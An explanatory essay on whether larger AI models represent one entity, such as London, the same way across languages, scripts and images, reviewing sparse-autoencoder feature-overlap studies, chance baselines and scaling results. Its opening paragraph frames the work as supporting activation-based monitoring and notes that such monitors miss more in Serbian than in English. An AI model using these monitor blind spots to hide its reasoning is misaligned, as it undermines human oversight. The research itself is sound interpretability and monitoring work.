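# Do larger AI models represent the same entity the same way across languages, images and text?

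## One entity, several names and pictures: the question and the basic ideas

The capital of the United Kingdom is London in English, Londres in French and Spanish, and Лондон in Russian. A photograph of Tower Bridge and the Thames can also stand for it. Many current AI models accept all four as input. Any of the four presumably calls up the same idea in a person who knows the city. A model might likewise have a single internal representation of London, or it might have four largely unrelated ones, or something in between. Researchers can test this because they can record everything a model computes. Much of their work is on whether larger models come closer to a single representation than smaller ones do.

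The answer matters to anyone who monitors a model through its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Such monitoring has become more urgent because Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning (Lindsey 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). A monitor built on English text will catch the same content in another script or in a picture only to the extent that the model represents it the same way. Karne (2026, *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*) found that detectors of this kind miss more in Serbian than in English.

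### From a name to a list of numbers

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed list of whole words, word fragments and punctuation marks. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (Schüle, 2024) uses the simplest case, in which each word is one token, so "the cat sat on the mat" becomes six tokens. The model converts each token into a list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, each of which updates every list. Gemma-3-27B, an openly available Google model, has 62 layers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) describes the two kinds of component that update the lists. Attention moves information between token positions, and multi-layer perceptrons process the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model assigns a probability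 to every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

An activation is the set of numbers that a model computes at one layer while processing an input. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares activations to neural activity in a brain, and they are about as hard to interpret. They also depend on context. In Schüle's example, "play" has different representations in "the children play" and "theatrical play". The representation of "London" should likewise differ between a sentence about the novelist Jack London and one about the Underground. Researchers therefore can't just look up a model's vector for London. They feed in a sentence, choose a layer and a position (often the last token), and record the activation there.

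The tokenizer makes this question hard for names in different scripts. London and Londres at least share their first four letters. Лондон has two letters that look like the "o" in London, but computers store Cyrillic and Latin letters under different code numbers, and the tokenizer works only with these codes. Serbian is the clearest example, because its speakers use both alphabets and a fixed rule converts one into the other without loss. In *One Language, Two Scripts*, Karne (2026) reports that the Gemma tokenizer splits the two versions of a Serbian sentence into nearly the same number of tokens, but with none in common. Nothing in the tokens shows that the two versions are related, so if their activations are similar in later layers, the model must have learned the connection in training.

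A photograph gives a model even fewer clues that it shows the same entity, because it involves no spelling. A model that takes images typically cuts the picture into small patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers.

### Features and sparse autoencoders

The first approach to reading activations, looking for a single neuron (one number in the list) that stands for London, mostly failed. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that was active for academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several neurons and uses each neuron for several concepts.

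Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean cat, 1 and 3 mean chair, and 2 and 3 mean bread. We can write cat as (1, 1, 0), chair as (1, 0, 1) and bread as (0, 1, 1). An activation of (1, 2, 1) is then cat plus bread, which can't be read from any single neuron. Each combination is a direction in the space of possible activations, and a direction that responds to one recognisable thing is called a feature.

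In a real model nobody knows the directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool that learns them from a large collection of the model's activations. It rewrites an activation **h** as a sum of a few features drawn from a large learned dictionary:

**h** ≈ a₁**v**₁ + a₂**v**₂ + a₃**v**₃ + …

The dictionary approximates **h** as a sum of features **v**, each multiplied by a number a, zero or positive, for how strongly that feature is active (some versions add a constant). It is trained so that the sum comes close to **h** and nearly all of the a's are zero. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) reports that typical dictionaries have ten thousand to a hundred thousand features, with hundreds active at a time. Karne's study of feature labels used a sparser kind, with 16,384 features and only ten to twenty active. Either way, each input gives a short list of active features, so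 comparing "London" with "Лондон" roughly means comparing two lists. A shared feature is one that responds to the same content in more than one language or modality, such as text or images.

The features never add up to **h** exactly, and *Language Defaults Before Content* stresses that any analysis of features misses the remainder. If a model stored the difference between London and Londres in that remainder, the two names would look more alike than they are. Feature labels can also be inaccurate. There are too many features for people to inspect, so a language model usually reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short label. Astral Codex Ten describes a feature labelled "God" that turned out to respond to vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text in general. It also reports that different teams got different dictionaries from the same model.

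The case against single neurons is also disputed. Nick Cammarata of the research company Goodfire estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) have one main function. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *I Can See Everything*, calls this an important update but considers much of the excitement about it overblown. If Cammarata is right, SAEs become less necessary, but the question about London doesn't change, because we can ask whether a neuron responds to all four inputs, just as we can with a feature.

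We should not expect a model to have a single "London feature". When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, for the capital of the state containing Dallas, they found several features connected with Texas and grouped them by hand. When they replaced that group with the corresponding one for California, the model answered "Sacramento". An entity's representation is more like a cluster of features than a single feature, and two clusters can partly overlap.

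### Sense and reference

Philosophers studied a version of this problem long before AI models existed. In *On Sense and Reference* (1892), the German logician Gottlob Frege asked how a statement of identity can tell us something new. He takes a triangle and draws lines a, b and c from each corner to the midpoint of the opposite side. The point where a meets b is also the point where b meets c. Learning this adds to our knowledge of geometry, even though both descriptions refer to the same point. His better-known example is the evening star and the morning star, which are both the planet Venus.

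Frege's solution was to give every name both a reference and a sense. The reference is the object the name stands for, also called the referent or entity. The sense contains what he called the mode of presentation, the way the name presents the object to us. "Evening star" and "morning star" have one referent and two senses, so someone can fully understand both names and still have to learn that they name the same planet.

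For Frege, a sense is public. Every competent speaker can grasp it, unlike the private image in one person's head. Schüle retells Frege's comparison with looking at the moon through a telescope, in which the moon is the referent, the image in the telescope is the sense, and the image on the observer's retina is the private conception. A model's activation belongs to one system, as the retinal image does, so it would be a mistake to call it a Fregean sense. The narrower idea of a mode of presentation does apply to models. It is the way a referent is given to a thinker or a model, such as under a certain name or in a picture. The city is the referent, and London, Londres, Лондон and the photograph are four modes of presentation.

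The names London and Londres seem to differ in sense as well as spelling. *From Form(s) to Meaning* (2024), which tests whether language models stay consistent when the wording changes, reads Frege loosely on this point and allows that a translation may shift the sense. French texts about Londres differ from English texts about London in which facts they report and how often, and a reader of both still has to find out that they concern the same city. Saul Kripke's fictional Frenchman Pierre, who thinks Londres is pretty and London is ugly, never finds this out. A model starts training in a similar position, because the names appear in different texts and it has no information at the outset that they refer to the same city.

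### Three pictures of what the model has learned

At least three arrangements would let a model answer questions about London correctly in every language.

- (a) One merged concept. Past the early layers, every mode of presentation leads to the same representation of the city, and nothing in that representation reveals which one came in.
- (b) A shared core plus retained information. The same features represent the city each time, and alongside them others keep track of the language, the script or the modality.
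- (c) Parallel representations linked by translation. The model has one representation for each mode of presentation, and has learned to convert between them.

Picture (a) cannot be true of the whole model, because a model that answers French questions in French must keep the information that the question was French. The claim worth testing is a weaker one, that the merging is complete in some layers for the features that represent the city itself, while the model tracks the language elsewhere in the text.

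The best-known case for (b) concerns the adjective "small". Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku give its opposite in English, French and Chinese. They found features for smallness and oppositeness that did not depend on the language, along with features that tracked the language of the quotation and steered the answer to the right word. Of the 27 features in the multilingual groups, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 mattered enough to the answer to survive in the simplified diagrams for all three. The shared features were therefore not equally important in each language.

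A core can also favour one language, which is still a form of picture (b). Schut and colleagues argue that models privilege English representations, and Wendler and colleagues place the shared representation closest to English. Lindsey and colleagues conclude instead that the features are genuinely multilingual but that English is the default output. The features for "large", for example, connect more directly to the English word than to the French or Chinese one.

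Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes (c) as a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" running in parallel. An older result shows how well separate representations could work. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) recounts that researchers trained word representations separately on different languages and found that a rotation turned one set into the other closely enough to translate words. They could find the rotation without any translated word pairs. Two representations related in this way match almost point for point but may still have no direction in common, so a model's ability to translate London into Londres is not evidence against (c). Under (b), the model uses the same features in both languages, so changing those features should affect both.

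A model can share representations across languages in some layers and for some entities but not others. The first layers handle tokens and the last ones prepare words in a particular language, so both are bound to be more language-specific than the middle layers. The representations of a capital city's names might merge if the city appears in millions of documents, while those of a village's Serbian and Hungarian names stay separate.

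### What "scale" and "convergence" mean

"Larger" has three senses in claims that larger models merge representations of the same entity more. The simplest is the number of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *One Language, Two Scripts* compares Gemma-3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters, a hundredfold range within one family. "Scale" without a qualifier means parameter count.

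A second sense is the amount of training data, where the mixture can matter as much as the total. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) describes models retrained with different proportions of English and other languages, and reports that shared representations form even when no language dominates. The third sense is model generation. A newer release usually differs from its predecessor in parameters, data and training method, so an improvement cannot be attributed to any one of them. Comparisons between commercial models can have the same problem. Anthropic attributes Claude 3.5 Haiku's greater sharing, compared with a smaller model, to "model scale", but the two models may well differ in other ways too.

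"Convergence" also has two meanings. It can mean that several modes of presentation lead to the same representation inside one model, which is the question about London, or that separately trained models come to resemble one another. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that as networks grow and take in more data, their representations approach a common representation of the world, whether they learn from text or from images. Two separate models have no features in common to count, so the tests compare which items each model places close together. One test takes a set of captioned images, finds each image's nearest neighbours in the vision model and its caption's nearest neighbours in the language model, and counts the items that appear in both lists.

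Even perfect agreement on such a test could not show that a single model has merged its representations, because the two representations would still be in separate models, much like the rotated word lists. The trend itself is also in doubt. According to *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026), stronger language models tend to agree better with vision models, but this trend levels off among recent ones. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) recovers the trend for newer models when the captions are clean and informative, but the agreement stays well below that between two models of the same modality. In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) trace the mismatch to the data and expect it to persist at any scale. Adding parameters may also be an inefficient way to increase alignment. *Proving and Improving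 the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* reports an alignment score of 0.184 for a text model with 109 million parameters, trained on web image captions to predict representations instead of the next word. Qwen2.5-72B, which is about 660 times larger, scored 0.154.

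## How to measure whether two languages activate the same features

Within a single model, we can run one sparse autoencoder on the model's activations for both texts and count the features they share. The harder parts are deciding what to compare and estimating how much two unrelated texts would overlap.

### From translated sentences to a number

The procedure starts with texts that have the same meaning in both languages. Researchers often take them from FLORES+, a collection of professionally translated sentences from news, educational and travel writing. Machine-written versions need checking, because a mistranslation lowers the measured feature overlap for reasons unrelated to the model. In Karne's study of feature labels, native speakers accepted 96% of the machine-written English paraphrases unchanged but only 71% of the Serbian ones, and corrected the rest.

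The next step is to choose a layer and a token position. Most studies of single sentences use the final token, because each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so only the final position can contain information from the whole sentence.

The sparse autoencoder then turns each activation into a list of active features. The method ignores how strongly each feature fires, so a feature that is strong in English and weak in Serbian counts as fully shared. This on/off count is less crude with the dictionaries Karne used, because they set a feature to zero unless it passes a learned threshold. At layer 31, the typical active feature fired at 1.67 times its threshold, and only about one in nine was within 10% of it.

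The usual score for comparing two lists A and B is the Jaccard overlap, the number of features active for both texts divided by the number active for either:

J = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Suppose an English sentence about London and its French translation each activate 15 features and have 8 of them in common. The two lists together contain 15 + 15 − 8 = 22 different features, so their overlap, or Jaccard score (J), is 8/22 = 0.36. Jaccard scores generally look low, even when the lists share more than half their entries, as they do here. When the lists are equally long, the share of each list that also appears in the other is 2J/(1 + J), which here is 8/15, or 53%. When the lists differ in length, the score can't reach 1. For example, a list of 15 and a list of 30 can score at most 0.5.

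### Subtracting what unrelated texts share

A score of 0.36 is hard to interpret without knowing what two unrelated sentences would score. Some features respond to the end of a sentence and others to newspaper prose, so they will be active for both texts whatever the texts are about. Unrelated sentences will therefore score higher than they would if features fired at random. Two random draws of 15 features from a dictionary of 16,384 would have 0.014 features in common on average, for an overlap below 0.001.

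Bogdanov and Huang (2026) report an extreme case in *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders*. They had five small models solve school mathematics problems in six languages and counted the features active in both languages of each pair. Around 90% of Gemma-3-4B's active features were shared, a Jaccard overlap of about 0.82. The figure was about the same regardless of the problem, so most of the overlap cannot reflect what a particular problem said, even though it makes the model look as if it has almost completely merged its languages. Some of the most consistently shared features across the five models marked punctuation at the end of sentences.

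The remedy is a random baseline, the overlap between unrelated texts in the same pair of languages and scripts. If the test compares English sentences with their Russian translations, the baseline compares English sentences with Russian translations of *other* sentences. Chance-corrected overlap then expresses how far the score has moved from the baseline towards a perfect match:

corrected overlap = (J − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

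Karne measured a mean overlap of 0.39 between English and Russian texts that had only their meaning in common, against a baseline of 0.13 for unrelated texts. Correcting for this baseline gives (0.39 − 0.13) / (1 − 0.13), or about 0.30. The translated pairs are about 30% of the way from unrelated texts to identical feature lists.

I would not read that as "30% merged", since identical lists are not a realistic target. Even an English sentence and its English paraphrase reached only 0.63 in the same model, so rewording alone accounts for much of the gap between 0.39 and 1.

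### Script, wording, language and meaning

Karne's experiment is the most careful use of this procedure so far, because it varies the properties of a text in a controlled way. It uses 300 FLORES+ sentences, each in English, Russian, Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin. Each version is paired with a paraphrase and with an unrelated sentence of nearly the same length, both in the same language and script, which makes 3,600 texts in total. Karne read the final token at every layer of Gemma-3-27B and averaged the overlap across layers. The last column below uses each mean to estimate the share of one text's features that the other text also activates.

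| What changes | Texts compared | Mean overlap | Share of each list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Script | Serbian Cyrillic and Serbian Latin, same sentence | 0.73 | 84% |
| Wording | English sentence and English paraphrase | 0.63 | 77% |
| Language | Serbian and Russian translations, both Cyrillic | 0.50 | 67% |
| Everything except meaning | English sentence and Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | 56% |

The script result depends on Serbian having two interchangeable alphabets. With most languages, changing the script changes other things too. Hindi and Urdu are closely related and use different scripts, but their vocabularies also differ. Writing Hindi in Latin letters keeps the vocabulary, but the formal transliterations researchers use are rare in training data, so the text is unfamiliar to the model as well as spelled differently. Serbian avoids both problems, so any difference between the feature lists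 is due to the script.

The script might still affect the overlap indirectly. The Cyrillic sentences averaged 45 tokens and the Latin ones 39.5, and a longer token sequence could activate different features. Karne found that the difference in token count explained only about 3% of the variation in overlap. The effect of how often each script appears in training is harder to rule out. Karne cites an estimate that Serbian text is about 70% Latin and 30% Cyrillic, so the model was probably trained on less Serbian in Cyrillic, which may account for some of the missing 0.27.

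Paraphrasing a text changes the active features more than writing it in a new alphabet does, even though the paraphrase probably keeps some of the original's tokens and the transliteration keeps none of its words as written. Serbian and Russian are both Slavic and have many related words, so their overlap of 0.50 is probably higher than it would be for two arbitrary languages. The English–Russian comparison is a stricter test and gives the best evidence here that some features follow content. Its overlap drops in the first layer or two, climbs to 0.57 in the lower-middle layers and then declines towards the output. The average of 0.39 therefore understates how much the two texts share at the best layer. Quoting only the peak would overstate the overlap, unless the researcher had picked the layer in advance.

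Only the last row of the table has a baseline that fits the correction formula. For the script comparison, Karne used the overlap between a Serbian Cyrillic sentence and an unrelated Russian one, which shows how much a shared script contributes on its own. For the language comparison, the baseline was the overlap between a Serbian Cyrillic sentence and an unrelated Serbian Latin one. These controls are sensible for Karne's purpose, but correcting for chance would require swapping them. The wording comparison has no random baseline, only the ceiling of 1.

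Karne's earlier, smaller study, *One Language, Two Scripts*, does have matching baselines. Averaged over five Gemma models, the same Serbian sentence in two scripts had an overlap of 0.58, against 0.28 for unrelated sentences in two scripts, which corrects to 0.42. Paraphrases within one language and script had an overlap of 0.54 against a baseline of about 0.28, which corrects to 0.36. Changing the script still reduces overlap less than paraphrasing does, but only slightly.

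### Choices that change the answer

The two studies also show how much a raw score depends on the set-up. Both made the same comparison between Serbian scripts in Gemma-3-27B, but the earlier study found a score of 0.65 and the later one 0.73. The earlier study used 30 sentences instead of 300, a few layers instead of all of them, and a dictionary four times as wide with more features active at once.

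Reading only the final token can inflate the measured overlap, because most sentences end in a full stop, which is the same character in Cyrillic and Latin text. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) compared the activations at the end of 38,000 prompts with the activations for single tokens on their own. They were very similar, and the prompt's own last token was often close to the best match. So part of the overlap Karne measured may come from the full stop. Most of it can't, because unrelated English and Russian sentences usually end in full stops too, and their overlap is only 0.13, equivalent to about 23% of each list.

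The alternatives also have problems. When Karne averaged over all positions (mean pooling), the four comparisons stayed in the same order, but the scores varied erratically from layer to layer. Taking the maximum over positions pushed nearly every score towards 1. In long texts, the same step falls at different positions in different languages, so Bogdanov and Huang counted backwards from the end of the model's reasoning.

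Lindsey and colleagues counted every feature active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, using English, French and Chinese, with unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages as the baseline. They found the most overlap in the middle layers. This method lets every part of the text contribute, but Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) later reported that its scores rise with the length of the text. Longer texts might simply collect more accidental matches, or the model might understand a passage better once it has read more of it. The researchers therefore compared the first sentences of paired English and French paragraphs, then the last sentences, and found more overlap in the last. In unrelated paragraphs, the last sentences overlapped less than the first, which accidental matches would not explain. They present this result as preliminary, but I think it is good evidence that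 context sharpens the shared representation. Scores for paragraphs and sentences are therefore not comparable.

When Karne widened the dictionary from 16,384 features to 262,000, all the overlaps fell by a similar amount and kept their order. Letting more features fire at once made the lists larger and noisier, again without changing the order. With Llama-3.1-8B and a dictionary built by another team, the script overlap was 0.48 instead of 0.73, but these two numbers can't separate the effect of the model from that of the dictionary.

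An overlap score depends on the dictionary as well as the model. Bogdanov and Huang trained two dictionaries on the same activations, one only to reconstruct them and the other also to give similar features to the same mathematics problem in different languages. At layer 20 of Qwen3-1.7B, the shared fraction was 18% with the first dictionary and 45% with the second.

The dictionary's training text also matters. *Multilingual Steering by Design* (2026) notes that most dictionaries are trained on English-only data, and argues that they weakly represent or miss both rarer language-specific features and patterns that hold across languages. It isn't clear which way this biases the overlap, because a dictionary with no feature for Serbian grammar will make Serbian and English look more alike than they are, while one that lacks a feature common to both will make them look less alike.

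Some researchers compare only the features that matter most for a task. *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (2025) compared the 20 features most useful to a text classifier in each language and found fairly small overlaps. Yet classifiers trained on English features worked on Russian text, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall, with a maximum of 1) of 0.89. With a cut-off as short as 20, a feature that ranks 15th in English and 25th in Russian counts as unshared even though it is useful in both.

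*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) uses the most extreme selection. Verma and colleagues estimated how often each neuron or feature is active in each language and kept only those active mainly in one. Then they converted non-Latin languages into Latin letters and repeated the selection. The sets selected before and after conversion typically overlapped by less than 0.3, and the sets for converted text had almost nothing in common with the English set either. These results show that the features which mark a language depend heavily on its script. They are compatible with Karne's results, because this selection removes any feature that responds to the same content in every language, which is the sort that Karne's method picks up, and there may be a large set of those that script barely affects. Together, the two results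 look like a shared core plus retained information, picture (b) of the three arrangements for London.

### Measures that do not use features

Three older measures avoid the problems of sparse autoencoders but have their own. In *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations*, Leino and Tiedemann (2026) tried all three on English–Finnish models they had trained themselves.

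Cosine similarity compares the directions of two activations, and is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. Translated sentences scored high in the middle layers, but so did random pairs of sentences, because all the model's activations lie in a narrow region of the space. The gap between the two scores is more informative than either score alone, but even an untrained model showed a clear gap, probably because translations often contain the same names and therefore share some tokens. Shared tokens could also inflate feature overlap between any two languages with a common alphabet.

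Canonical correlation finds combinations of the numbers in one language's activations that rise and fall together with combinations in the other's, across thousands of translated pairs. The trained models reached a correlation of about 0.7, well above both the untrained model and shuffled pairs, so they had learned something that connects the languages. But the measure ignores any linear conversion between the two sets of activations, so it can't distinguish one shared representation from two separate ones that are rotated copies of each other. Measuring feature overlap can distinguish them, at least in principle, because a rotated copy would generally activate different entries in the feature dictionary.

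The third approach is to count neurons whose activity indicates the language of the text. Leino and Tiedemann found most of these neurons in the first and last few layers. In two middle layers, the activity of close to 60% of neurons carried almost no information about the language. But a neuron that doesn't distinguish English from Finnish might track position in the sentence rather than meaning. Such counts are therefore good for locating language-specific processing, but they provide much less evidence about whether the remaining neurons represent the same content.

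### From a sentence to a single name

These scores compare whole sentences, so they don't yet show whether a model represents London the same way in both languages. If "London is the capital of the United Kingdom" and its Russian translation have an overlap of 0.4, the shared features might represent capitals, countries or encyclopedic statements, and none of them might represent London. A model could have a high sentence score while representing "London" and "Лондон" separately, or a low score while representing them the same way if many other features differ.

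A test of whether two languages activate the same features for an entity has to measure the model's activations at the entity's name. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (2024) summarises earlier work which found that models gather information about an entity at the last token of its name. Facts about the Space Needle, for instance, were concentrated at the final "le". The model can't gather these facts sooner, because a name that starts with "Space" could still be "Space Jam".

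The baseline also has to be stricter, using another famous capital in the same position instead of an unrelated sentence. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features in Gemma 2 models that respond to well-known entities of several different types, apparently marking only that the model recognises the name. Such a feature would be active for London, Лондон and Париж (Paris), but comparing London with an unrelated sentence would not reveal this. If London overlaps with Лондон no more than with Париж, the shared features represent a well-known city rather than London in particular.

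Even a high score at the name would not show how the model uses it. Gopal, Pravin and colleagues (2026), in *Same Entity, Different Script*, gave Qwen2.5-7B two names, such as a person's usual name and birth name, and asked in Marathi whether they belonged to the same person. The model recognised 35.1% of the true matches when both names were in Latin letters, but only 8.5% when both were in Devanagari, the script of Marathi and Hindi. It correctly rejected nearly all the false matches in both cases. Putting just one of the names in Latin letters raised recognition from 8.5% to between 29% and 35%, so having to connect two scripts was not the main obstacle.

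A model's activations can carry information about who is who from one script to another even when its answers do not. Gopal and colleagues trained a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, on Latin-script names only. It separated true from false Devanagari matches with 92.5% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on true matches and on false ones). Spelling might explain some of this, since a classifier that saw only the letters did equally well. When the researchers chose false matches with more similar names, the probe still reached 90.8%, while the spelling classifier fell to 79.6%. Much of the model's trouble in answering came from a badly placed threshold for saying yes. Adding one constant to its yes-or-no score raised its balanced accuracy from 52.5% to 87.9%.

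## Whether overlap between languages grows with model size

The best-known evidence that larger models share more between languages comes from the study of the word "small" in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The study also measured the feature overlap between English, French and Chinese versions of the same paragraphs, in Haiku and in a smaller Anthropic model. The proportion of shared features was more than twice as high in Haiku. The increase was especially large for English–Chinese and French–Chinese, the two pairs without a common alphabet.

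Some of the overlap between English and French may come from shared tokens, because the two languages use the same alphabet. English and Chinese share very few tokens, so greater overlap between them in a larger model suggests that the model has connected the two languages through meaning. Model size may not be the cause, however, because a model trained on more Chinese text would show the same pattern whatever its size.

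Because only two models were compared, any difference between them could explain Haiku's higher overlap. The smaller one is presumably the 18-layer research model described in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper on the method. Anthropic may well have trained Haiku on different data and for longer. The feature dictionaries may also differ in size. *Circuit Tracing* reports dictionaries of 300,000 to 10 million features for the 18-layer model and of up to 30 million for Haiku. A larger dictionary probably would not explain the higher overlap, since widening the dictionary lowered every overlap in Karne's tests on Gemma. But Karne's result may not apply to Anthropic's dictionaries, which are of a different kind. They are cross-layer transcoders, which reconstruct the output of the multi-layer perceptrons instead of the activation itself.

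Accidental matches in long texts are less of a concern here because both models process the same paragraphs, so length alone can't favour Haiku. If one model's dictionary has more features that fire for no good reason, that would still inflate its score, but the baseline of unrelated paragraphs should reveal most of the inflation.

### Five sizes of Gemma-3

Isolating the effect of size requires a series of models that differ in little else. Karne's smaller study comes closer to this, with 30 sentences and five Gemma-3 models from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The sentences are 7 to 13 words long in English, and the dictionaries have the same number of features at every model size. The first three rows below give the average overlaps, and the last two give them after the chance correction.

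| Serbian Latin against Serbian Cyrillic | 270M | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Sentence and paraphrase | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Unrelated sentences (baseline) | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| Same sentence, corrected | 0.14 | 0.32 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Sentence and paraphrase, corrected | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.33 |

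The corrected overlap between the scripts quadruples, from (0.50 − 0.42) / (1 − 0.42) = 0.14 for the smallest model to (0.65 − 0.21) / (1 − 0.21) = 0.56 for the largest. But the raw overlap rises by only 0.15 while the baseline falls by 0.21, so more than half of the widening gap between them comes from the baseline. In the paraphrase rows, the raw overlap between a sentence in one script and its paraphrase in the other doesn't rise at all. The corrected figure still goes from 0.13 to 0.33, entirely because unrelated sentences share less.

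The falling baseline mostly shows that the larger models are better at Serbian. In the 270M model, two unrelated Serbian sentences in the same script had an average overlap of 0.48, so about 65% of each feature list also appeared in the other. Two unrelated English sentences had an overlap of 0.35. The smallest model therefore gives Serbian sentences fairly similar representations regardless of topic, perhaps because many of the active features only mark the text as Serbian. In the 27B model, the overlaps are almost equal, at 0.21 for Serbian and 0.19 for English. A model has to distinguish Serbian sentences before it can match each one with its counterpart in the other alphabet, but it could learn to distinguish them without learning to match them.

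Karne's numbers do contain signs of merging that don't depend on the correction. When a sentence and its paraphrase are in the same Serbian script, putting one of them into the other script lowers the overlap from 0.61 to 0.49 in the smallest model, a loss of 0.12. The loss shrinks as the models get larger, to 0.07, 0.06, 0.04 and finally 0.03. Much of this shrinkage has nothing to do with content, because putting one of two *unrelated* sentences into the other script lowers the overlap by 0.06 in the smallest model and by almost nothing in the largest. The larger models seem to carry less information about the script at the end of a sentence, which is itself a kind of merging.

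This comparison also helps explain why the paraphrase row is flat. Karne suggests that two effects cancel out, because larger models are better at recognising the same content across scripts but also react more strongly to exact wording. The data fit this explanation well. In English, where script plays no part, the overlap between a sentence and its paraphrase falls from 0.63 in the smallest model to 0.48 in the largest. Karne attributes the fall to finer-grained features in the larger models, which can detect differences between paraphrases that a small model would miss.

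Whether changing the script of a Serbian sentence reduces overlap more than paraphrasing it also depends on model size. Averaged over the five models, changing the script reduces overlap less. In the 270M model the opposite is true, with an overlap of 0.50 after a change of script and 0.61 after a paraphrase. The two are about equal at 1B, and by 27B overlap is 0.65 after a change of script and 0.50 after a paraphrase. This reversal is harder to explain by a difference between dictionaries, because each comparison is within one model.

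However, thirty sentences is a small sample, and the measured rise depends on which sentences are compared. Karne also compared the 30 paraphrases across scripts, which should measure the same thing as comparing the 30 originals. The two results nearly agree in the four larger models, but in the 270M model the paraphrases scored 0.55 and the originals 0.50. The rise from the smallest model to the largest is therefore 0.10 with the paraphrases and 0.15 with the originals.

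### A check with 300 sentences

Karne's later study, with ten times as many sentences, repeats the comparison at three of the five sizes (1B, 12B and 27B). At all three, more of the active features stay the same when the script changes than when the language changes. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases also overlap well above their baseline, although the layer-by-layer results are noisier at 1B. Karne uses these results to check that the main findings hold at other sizes, and does not conclude from them whether overlap grows with model size.

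The two studies differ in how their baselines change with model size. In the later study, the baselines are nearly identical across the three models. One of them, the overlap between unrelated Serbian sentences in the two scripts, fell from 0.32 at 1B to 0.21 at 27B in the earlier study. If the baseline is in fact constant across these sizes, corrected overlap grows less than it appears to in the table. With a baseline of 0.21 for both models, the 1B model's corrected overlap would be about 0.41 instead of 0.32, and the increase to 0.56 at 27B would be 0.15 instead of 0.24.

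Differences in set-up could explain why the two studies disagree. The later study's sentences average about 20 words, so the final token has more content to represent. Its sparser feature lists may leave less room for features that only mark the text as Serbian. The earlier study covered only three or four layers of each model, and since overlap changes with depth, an unlucky choice of layers in one model could look like an effect of size. The later study also leaves out the 270M model, which had by far the highest baseline.

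The larger sample supports only part of the trend. The ranking of script, wording and language holds in models with 1B parameters or more, but the evidence that overlap between scripts grows with model size still comes from the 30-sentence study, and the fourfold increase depends heavily on one very small model.

### Shared grammar circuits

*Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues, 2026) looks for a size effect in another part of the model. It studies how models make a verb agree with its subject, as in Spanish *yo hablo* ("I speak") and *tú hablas* ("you speak"). Each prompt contains a verb, a request for its present tense and, at the end, a pronoun, so the model has to supply the matching verb form.

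The researchers used activation patching to find the components responsible. A model's attention consists of many separate units, called heads. For each head, they ran the model on the *tú* prompt but replaced that head's output with its output from the *yo* prompt, and measured how far the prediction moved from *hablas* towards *hablo*. This gave a map of the heads that matter for agreement in Spanish. They made the same kind of map for other languages and correlated the maps within each model. For languages that conjugate their verbs, the average correlation was 0.59 across the six models in the main experiment, so the same heads tend to matter for agreement in different languages.

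To test the effect of size, the researchers used twelve models and a smaller set of languages. The models included five sizes of BLOOM, a multilingual model family, from 560 million to 7.1 billion parameters, three sizes of Qwen2, from 0.5 to 7 billion, and two of Gemma 2. The researchers found no single monotonic relationship between parameter count and the similarity of the maps, which rose with size in some families and levelled off or barely changed in others.

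This weakens any general claim that bigger models share more, but it conflicts less with Karne's results than it first appears to, partly because of how Gidi and colleagues filtered their data. They kept only prompts that the model answered correctly, and dropped a language from a model's results if fewer than 50 usable prompts remained. This filter suits a study of how models produce correct agreement, but it also removes cases in which a small model has barely learned the language. Such cases probably explain Gemma-3-270M's poor Serbian results. Size might help a model learn a language but make little difference to how much it shares between languages after that.

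In the same experiments, models and languages with similar accuracy could still differ noticeably in how similar their maps were, so competence is at best part of the explanation. A head's importance for verb endings also provides little evidence about whether a model has one representation of London, because a model can share grammatical mechanisms across languages while representing their vocabularies separately, or the reverse.

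Gidi and colleagues found a clearer trend across eight saved versions of the 1.7-billion-parameter BLOOM model, taken between 1,000 and 300,000 training steps. Similarity between languages tended to rise over training, with some pairs jumping early and then levelling off, and others climbing slowly. The number of parameters stayed the same, so this growth came from training alone.

### Newer models, more text and larger vocabularies

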